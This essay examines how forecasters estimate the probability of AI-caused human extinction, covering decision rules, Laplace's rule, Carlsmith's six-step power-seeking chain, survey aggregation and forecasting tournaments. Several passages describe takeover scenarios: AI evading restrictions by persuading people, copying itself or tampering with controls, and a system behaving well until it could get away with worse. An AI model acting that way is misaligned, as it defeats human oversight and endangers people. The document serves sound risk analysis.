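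Scenario planners also work without probabilities at first. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 slows down, continues at its present rate or accelerates dramatically, and a planner can ask how a policy would perform in each case. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They trace a path that starts with harmful AI activity and continues through its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, a catastrophe for civilisation and a failure to recover, and they look for barriers at each stage. A barrier late in the path, such as the means to rebuild after a collapse, may help regardless of what caused the catastrophe. But a government with a limited budget needs at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is to decide how much such a barrier is worth.

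Precautionary rules guide decisions while the evidence is incomplete. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse, but does not specify what counts as cost-effective when the probability is unknown. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe, and in practice they resemble the worst-case rule.

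Such rules can also count against a precaution. If the government's precaution could *raise* the risk by a tenth, its worst case would be an 11% risk and an expected loss of 111 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the government would then reject the precaution, however small the chance of its backfiring. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI might backfire in this way.

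They advise governments to adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The 1-unit precaution fails this test unless it brings other benefits worth at least 1 unit, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks. The test helps identify policies that people can support whatever their estimate of p(doom). But it means judging policies only at the bottom of the range, where the case for acting against extinction is weakest.

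One reader of the original essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Wide access to powerful AI, for example, may be a good policy if the risk is negligible and a disastrous one if it is high. It would also be unfair to test only new policies, because doing nothing is better than buying the precaution at 0.1% but 9 units worse at 10%. If a policy must be best across the whole range, neither option passes.

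### Starting from the risk we would accept

Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest probability of extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than estimating the probability itself. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover, and AI poses no risk of extinction. After a takeover, either everyone dies immediately or the AI serves human interests and consumption grows by 30% a year. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year and gives extinction a value of zero. If *p* is the probability that a takeover causes extinction, *W*₀ is total welfare without a takeover and *W*₁ is total welfare if the takeover goes well, then a takeover is worth (1 − *p*)*W*₁, and the planner breaks even at *p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

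The extinction risk the planner would accept depends heavily on risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, there is a limit to how good life can become, and the planner would accept only 0.28%. At 2, the planner would accept about 0.001%. The growth rate matters much less. With risk aversion at 1.5, raising post-takeover growth from 5% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

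Their planner would also accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at a discount rate of 3%, welfare in 196 years counts for only about 0.3% as much as welfare today. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would require a delay of more than 3,500 years.

The 0.28% also depends on how far people's consumption exceeds the minimum they need to survive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times this minimum. If the minimum were a dollar a day, that would be about $17 million per person per year. With a multiple of 100, their formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6%. Hubinger's 10% would still be too high, but the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, which exceeds 0.28%, would be well within the limit. These comparisons are rough because the planner's figure, unlike the forecasts, assumes a takeover.

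Break-even probabilities make a dispute easier to settle. Two people who estimate the risk at 3% and 30% don't need to agree if the threshold is 0.28%, because both estimates are above it. Someone still has to show whether the true risk is above or below the threshold, and that is harder when the threshold itself could be 0.28% or 6%.

### Bayesian objections

Bayesians reply that two arbitrary numbers are no better than one. Someone who cannot say why the probability is 10% rather than 9% also cannot say why the upper bound is 10% rather than 9%. Under the worst-case rule, the government should buy the precaution at a cost of 9.5 units if the upper bound is 10% but not if it is 9%, and the other opinions in the range make no difference.

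The weighted rule has a similar problem. Equal weights on 0.1% and 10% lead to the same decision about the precaution as a single probability of 5.05%. An official who chooses the weights has therefore chosen a single number, at least for this decision.

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that ranges also allow plainly bad choices. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You would struggle to name a single probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so suppose you settle on a range of 10% to 90%. You are then offered two bets in turn. One pays you $15 if the next object is toothpaste and costs you $10 if it isn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them, because the first is worth taking above 40% and the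 second below 60%. But under the permissive rule you may refuse both, and under the worst-case rule, applied to each bet separately, you must refuse both, because each has an expected loss of $7.50 at the worse end of your range.

You could avoid this by judging the two bets as a single plan. Governments often can't, because they consider policies years apart and don't know what will come next. A government that followed the permissive rule could reject a treaty on AI because the risk might be 0.1%, and later reject a cheap relaxation of controls because the risk might be 10%.

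Bradley argues that some versions of the theory still do better than single probabilities on coherence, learning from evidence and independence from how a question is worded. But the strongest practical case for a range doesn't depend on any of the disputed rules. The government's precaution would be worth buying at every probability from 0.1% to 10% if it cost 0.05 units, and at none of them if it cost 20. Officials need to narrow the range only for precautions that cost between 0.1 and 10 units.

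## How a probability is built for an event that has never happened

Humanity has never gone extinct, so forecasters can't narrow a range of 0.1% to 10% by counting past cases. They work instead from how long people have survived, how often smaller disasters happen, or scenarios that they divide into steps. Careful forecasters also allow for the chance that their reasoning is wrong.

### Counting years without an extinction

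The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that covers events that have not happened yet. After *n* trials without the event, it gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next trial. The rule assumes that every risk from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. If the yearly risk is *p*, humanity survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each year of survival makes the high risks less plausible. Averaging all the possible values of *p*, weighted by these probabilities, gives

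∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule gives a risk of about 1 in 200,000 for next year. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years, which gives 1 in 82. If we count only the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the rule gives 1 in 6. Next year would extend all three records, so a forecaster needs some other reason to choose one. For a record of *n* years, the risk over the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), and the three answers can still differ widely.

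| Record | Laplace's rule, next year | Laplace's rule, next ten years | Yearly risk at which so long a survival has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of modern humans | 1 in 200,002 | 0.005% | 1 in 87,000 |
| 80 years with nuclear weapons | 1 in 82 | 11% | 2.8% |
| 4 years of recent AI | 1 in 6 | 67% | 44% |

The 67% comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption. His rule gives a probability of 1 in 2 before the first trial, and four years without the event lower that only to 1 in 6. The rule would also give a 1 in 6 chance that a chocolate bar launched four years ago will wipe out humanity next year. Someone who initially put the chocolate bar's chance at one in a million would still put it at about one in a million today.

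Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use no starting assumption and look for risks so high that our survival would have been very unlikely. At a constant risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so they are almost certain that the natural risk is lower than that. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, so they rule out that risk with only modest confidence. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, they can say with the same modest confidence that the risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

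The last column of the table applies the one-in-ten test to all three records. The four-year record of recent AI is too short to rule out a yearly risk of 40%. This is not evidence that the risk is near 40%, because the record fits a tiny risk at least as well.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. For newer dangers, they rely on judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest ceiling. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, so this estimate is no longer calculated from the record.

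### Counting births instead of years

The choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of when to start. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) counts births and defends a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that you should not expect to be unusually early among all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born. If your place in the birth order is random, the chance that humanity ends within the next *B* births is *B*/(*B* + 100 billion). At 140 million births a year, that is about 0.14% for next year. Simpson allows for uncertainty about how many people have lived and puts the risk at about 0.2% a year, or 13% by the end of this century.

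Laplace's rule gave 1 in 200,000 from the same 200,000 years of survival. Counting births instead of years makes the estimated risk nearly 300 times higher because far more people are born each year now than in most of the past. Simpson's figure depends only on the number of births, so it would be the same if nobody had ever invented nuclear weapons or AI.

Simpson warns against starting the count of births at a recent landmark. Relatively few people have been born since the first nuclear weapons, but he thinks we should not infer that few are still to come. There is always a recent landmark, and we cannot see the ones just ahead of us. Somebody born in Scotland would make the same mistake if they guessed how many people live further north by counting only the people born between there and the Mediterranean.

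His warning is a reason not to treat 1 in 82 or 1 in 6 as an estimate, but 1945 is not an arbitrary date. People start the count there because nuclear weapons were the first things people made that might be able to kill everyone, and we can't tell from the earlier 200,000 years how safe such weapons are.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Anyone who examines humanity's record belongs to a species that survived, so they would find no extinction in it however dangerous the past had been. Suppose a species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Every species able to date its own fossils would then have survived at least 200,000 years, whether it had been safe or extremely lucky, so its survival through that period would not be evidence of how dangerous the period was.

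Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that science must take a fixed time to develop. If the timing depends on chance, the few high-risk species that develop science will mostly do so early. For example, if species face a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 and science takes a million years to arrive on average, those that develop it before dying out typically do so within about a thousand years. Their scientists therefore find a short record of survival. Humanity's record is long, which is still evidence against a high risk. When science depends on a single chance step, correcting for survivorship less than doubles the upper limits on extinction risk. Archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing was not fixed, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar changes in Europe and western Asia.

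Other species provide a check, because whether they survived has little to do with whether humans exist to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The usual estimates for mammals go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, well below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000. Researchers have counted 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

No other species has built nuclear weapons or AI, so comparison with other species can't check estimates for the dangers people worry about most. Smaller disasters can provide a partial check. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of people to record it, so survivorship bias hardly affects what we can infer from the absence of such a war since 1945.

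### From small disasters to large ones

For asteroids, researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about every 6 million years. Multiplying the diameter by five makes impacts twelve times rarer. On that trend, an asteroid at least 10 km across would hit about every 17 million years. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about that size and happened 66 million years ago, so the extrapolated frequency is probably several times too high. Any forecast of extinction from AI should be expected to have a larger error.

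The probability that a given impact would kill everyone is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much dust the impact throws up, how long the dust blocks the sun and what people find to eat. Estimates of frequency can also disagree. One study estimated that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 1.1 million years, and a later one estimated once every 17,000 years. But people survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, so most eruptions of this size probably don't threaten the species.

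The method works for asteroids because small and large ones come from the same source, cause damage in the same way and do not respond to what people do. People dispute whether AI incidents, such as the break-ins by swarms of agents in the summer of 2026, are related to extinction as small asteroids are to large ones. Someone who fears extinction can say that systems are already pursuing goals by means nobody authorised, and that only their limited abilities kept the damage small. A sceptic can call the same events security failures, which companies investigate and fix.

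Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step on a path to disaster does not automatically support the whole path, and that known failures in existing systems do not by themselves establish a probability of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* says that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. A probability of extinction therefore can't be extrapolated from a count of hacked computers.

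AI incidents also change the likelihood of later ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and better safety practices, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. A run of small incidents could therefore make a large one less likely. But he points out that a system with long-term aims might behave well until it could expect to get away with something worse, so a period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

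The incidents can still be evidence about extinction even though they aren't small versions of it. Suppose that people who expect disaster would have given a 90% chance to break-ins like these by 2026, and people who don't would have given 60%. The break-ins are then 1.5 times as likely on the first view. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the probability of extinction at 10% should raise it to about 14%. If both groups had given the break-ins the same chance, the estimate should stay at 10%.

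### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

The best-known attempt to build a probability of AI catastrophe from its parts is in a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
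|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
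| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. This is a probability of existential catastrophe, not of extinction. If half of these catastrophes killed everyone, his unrounded figure would imply about a 2.6% probability of extinction.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Modest increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would give 10.4%, and few people could explain why 40% is right and 46% is wrong. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

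The number of steps affects the answer. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get more than about 35% from a chain of ten, however strong the case. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also forget to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. The fourth step, for example, is a trillion-dollar disaster, which is much less surprising than it seems today if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

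Using fewer steps can cause the opposite error, because a single step can hide several conditions that must all hold. The fifth step, for example, requires that the systems get enough resources, that governments fail to contain them, and that their hold on power lasts. Someone who would give the whole step 40% might give each condition 60%, assuming the earlier ones hold, which multiplies to only 22%. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts that this check is worth much, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

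He calls his result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen by another route. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or a system might fall short of his definition and still seize power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition does not cover people who use AI to take power for themselves, or disasters in which no AI seeks power. If his six figures are too high, however, the true risk could be below 5% even with every other route included.

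Sienicki and Sienicki reject using one chain for every kind of AI risk. A system that people misuse may be working as its makers intended, so a step about unintended goals doesn't apply to misuse. People might also gradually hand over decisions to AI and lose power for good without any disaster, which would skip the trillion-dollar step.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can understate the chance that they all fail, because the same institutions may support more than one of them. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a 1% chance of an event that disables all of them, such as the collapse of a government that runs them, the chance of complete failure is about 1%, a hundred times higher.

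### Uncertainty about every step

Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that multiplying best guesses gives a misleading picture. He asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, leaving out whether advanced AI would arrive and adding whether people would deliberately give it catastrophic tasks. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI out of human control, assuming advanced AI existed. The average was 23.2% when he asked for that probability directly, but his headline estimate was only 1.6%.

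A smaller example shows how the average risk can be higher than the risk in most cases. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. Of the eight combinations, one has a risk of 73%, three have 8.1%, three have 0.9% and one has 0.1%. The risk is below 10% in seven of the eight, because a single unlikely step is enough to make it low. Bates combined his respondents' answers into many artificial forecasts and found the same pattern, with a risk below 3% in more than half of them.

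Bates got his headline figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the many low forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. A critic objected that this is the wrong average for deciding what to do. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether the risk is 1% or 49%, and you don't know the result. The overall chance of disaster is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and a gambler who used it would turn down good bets. The ordinary average of Bates's forecasts was about 9.65%, six times his figure.

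The critic is right about the overall probability. Bates replied that he cared less about which average to use than about the spread of possible risks, and he urged funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

The steps may also be linked. If whatever makes one step likely makes the others likely too, the risk in the three-step example is either 73% or 0.1%, and the average rises to about 36%, even though nobody's estimate of any single step has changed. A forecaster who asks different people about different steps could easily miss such a link.

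### Models that may be too complex to study

A model that researchers could analyse, like those astronomers use for orbits, would be better than some of these judgements. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true.

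They compare the problem to an argument over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle that argument, however exact it is in other ways. A model for testing the AI hypothesis likewise has to include the things the argument depends on. It can't give the AI one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", because part of the argument is that harm is hard to define. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings, and at least one outcome must represent human extinction. The AI must also have a way round any restriction, for instance by persuading people to help, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or doing something its designers did not foresee. The model also has to be a serious attempt to describe the real world.

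Each requirement makes the model more complicated. To prove anything with it, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategies, which they can do for some forms of poker but not for the real world. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that no model can both represent the danger and be simple enough to study rigorously. Experiments might not help either, because they could require building increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that current science might be unable to establish whether AI poses a real danger of extinction.

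They suspect this but have not proved it, and they say researchers could still run experiments in a model too complicated for proofs, or split the question into parts and study each in a simpler model. Even a proof of the hypothesis would not give Carlsmith any of his percentages, because the hypothesis concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Someone would still have to judge how close real systems will come to that.

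### When the argument itself is wrong

A forecaster who calculates a tiny probability has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is then just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility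 that the argument is flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at only 20 to 40 million years because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft near Mars because one program used imperial units and another metric.

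Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, including Ord, appear to have made a small error. They write that a species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Their formula gives e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million. The apparent error doesn't affect their conclusions.

Particle physics has produced some of the smallest estimates. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists calculated a chance of less than 2 in a billion a year that it would create a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, far higher than the risk the physicists reported. The safety case did have a flaw, because it used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody can live on a planet that has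 already been destroyed. This makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence than it seems. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would cause a disaster by making a black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

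Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that a conclusion is wrong. Mangano and a colleague argued in a paper that any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a billion.

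Ord and colleagues still wanted more work done before the collider started. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such a low figure, but there was no clear basis for a higher one either. The formula's weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster when the best available argument has failed, which can usually be estimated only by judgement. They argue that the formula doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no proof that this is safe is perfect, because not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

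The formula has a different effect on forecasts about AI, because most of them are not tiny. Suppose somebody accepts Carlsmith's 5% but thinks there is a 50% chance that his argument is badly flawed. Their overall figure is 3% if they would put the risk at 1% without his argument, and 12.5% if they would put it at 20%, perhaps because they worry about routes he left out. Allowing for error moves an estimate towards what the forecaster would believe without the argument, which for AI may be lower or higher.

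Very low estimates are more vulnerable to mistakes in the reasoning behind them. A person who says that AI has a one in 30 million chance of causing extinction, because it could never get the physical means, has to be almost perfectly sure of that reason. If there is a 1% chance that the reason is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000. This is a good argument against calling the risk negligible because of a single consideration, but it doesn't support an estimate of 10%.

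Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a theory on smaller and more common disasters. Anyone who forecasts a 5% chance of AI takeover should therefore also say how many lesser AI disasters to expect first. Carlsmith's figures do this in part. They imply a 14% chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which people could observe and which is nearly three times as likely as a catastrophe.

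### The space shuttle before its first disaster

NASA also had to judge the risk of losing a space shuttle before it had lost one. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart after launch because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. Price recalls that NASA's managers told the inquiry they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, asked engineers, who estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

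The shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing a crew, so Laplace's rule would have given 1 in 26. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 launches, or about 1 in 68, by the time it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been. Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the accident, so hindsight may have raised them. But six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the boosters, had warned his managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The night before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours against launching in the cold. Their managers first agreed and then, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

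Price uses the case to answer people who say that engineers had objective probabilities for the shuttle and nobody has them for AI. He thinks the difference is only one of degree. There had been no large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and officials who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed figures based on experts' judgement. Waiting doesn't free them from this, because doing nothing is also a choice with risks. He accepts that the cases differ in other ways. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they were worried about, they were advising on a launch the next morning, and NASA had procedures for hearing them, even if they failed.

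Price is right about how people make such estimates. The engineers could see that 1 in 100,000 was absurd without a previous disaster, because they knew which part might fail and in what weather. AI researchers have less evidence because nobody has yet built the system they worry about, but they can test some of its parts.

The difference is greater in how well the estimates can be checked. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the seals and flew the shuttle another 110 times, so anyone can now compare the managers' and engineers' figures with what happened.

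## Whether skill at ordinary forecasts carries over to extinction

People could compare the engineers' and managers' figures because the shuttle kept flying. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so the nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on other questions. Someone who has been right about elections, wars and prices may also be a good judge of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has spent several years testing this.

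### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed and revised them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups argued and revised again. Finally, everyone saw what the other groups had written and could change their forecasts once more. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

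The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They could not reward accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100, so on some questions they paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts. They also paid for explanations that persuaded others.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give them for pandemics and nuclear weapons too, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook on danger as well as knowledge of each subject.

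The AI experts disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI. A quarter of them put it at 0.25% or less, below the typical superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

The groups disagreed more about worse disasters. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and experts gave 10.25%, which is 2.6 times as much. When Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk that dangerous new biology would cause *extinction*, the experts' figure was 140 times the superforecasters'. He wants to know whether speeding up science does more good than harm. It does if the superforecasters are right, unless one values the far future extremely highly, but it may not if the experts are right. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and calls the tournament's forecasts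 the best that anyone could feasibly produce, though not necessarily correct.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. They support this explanation with the finding that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones.

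The tournament's design may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled arguing in writing with mostly anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were an unusual group, since 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who had already heard the other side's arguments had no reason to change their forecasts when they heard them again.

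### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions nobody could score. Suppose two teams have to estimate the chance of a nuclear war by 2100, and each earns more the closer it comes to the other's answer. The teams can't talk to each other. They could both write 50%, but neither knows that the other will. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

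Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable outcomes. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both did better than a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the experiment had 1,284 participants and ten forecasting tasks, and that people under the two scoring methods spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. It also notes that participants under reciprocal scoring had to predict the answers of separately recruited superforecasters. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people will work hard to match a skilled group, but not that people who predict one another will arrive at the truth.

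In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor name two assumptions behind scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. Forecasters must be able to get closer to the truth with more effort, and they must have no easier way to predict what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. The second became doubtful once the tournament's results were published, because entrants in a future tournament can look up the old medians of 3% and 0.38% and adjust them slightly. If everyone does this, the answers will converge even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

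The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every cause. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants thought extinction unlikely, so those who agreed with them had an easier task. Their skill at this task may therefore not show that the low estimates are better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. If most participants had been worried, the same tendency would have made the sceptics look less skilful.

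Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scores. They argue that it would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only for one to five years ahead.

### Twenty-two people who tried to find out why they disagreed

After the tournament, the institute brought together a smaller group of 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. The participants who were worried about AI, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

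The two sides' main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found could be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would move from 0.12% to 20% only after seeing evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. It is hard to think of a test result before 2030 that both sides would consider that strong.

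The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. This question covers more outcomes than existential catastrophe, so these figures can't be compared directly with 0.12% and 20%. But they suggest that the sceptics found serious harm from AI plausible and mainly doubted that the worst would happen this century. If so, a good record on questions about the next year or two is weak evidence about which side is right, because they disagree about what happens between a few decades and a few centuries from now.

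### The effect of how the question is asked

The institute gave members of the public examples of rare events and asked them for odds instead of a percentage. Their median estimate for human extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Because the institute made both changes at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop.

The format probably has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says that people generally see a 5% chance as smaller than a "1 in 20" chance, so someone expressing a given amount of worry might choose a lower probability when answering in odds. But this can hardly explain a factor of 600,000. The examples may have had a larger effect, because they showed people what a probability far below 1% looks like. Most percentages people meet in daily life, such as the chance of rain or of a party winning an election,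 are much larger.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

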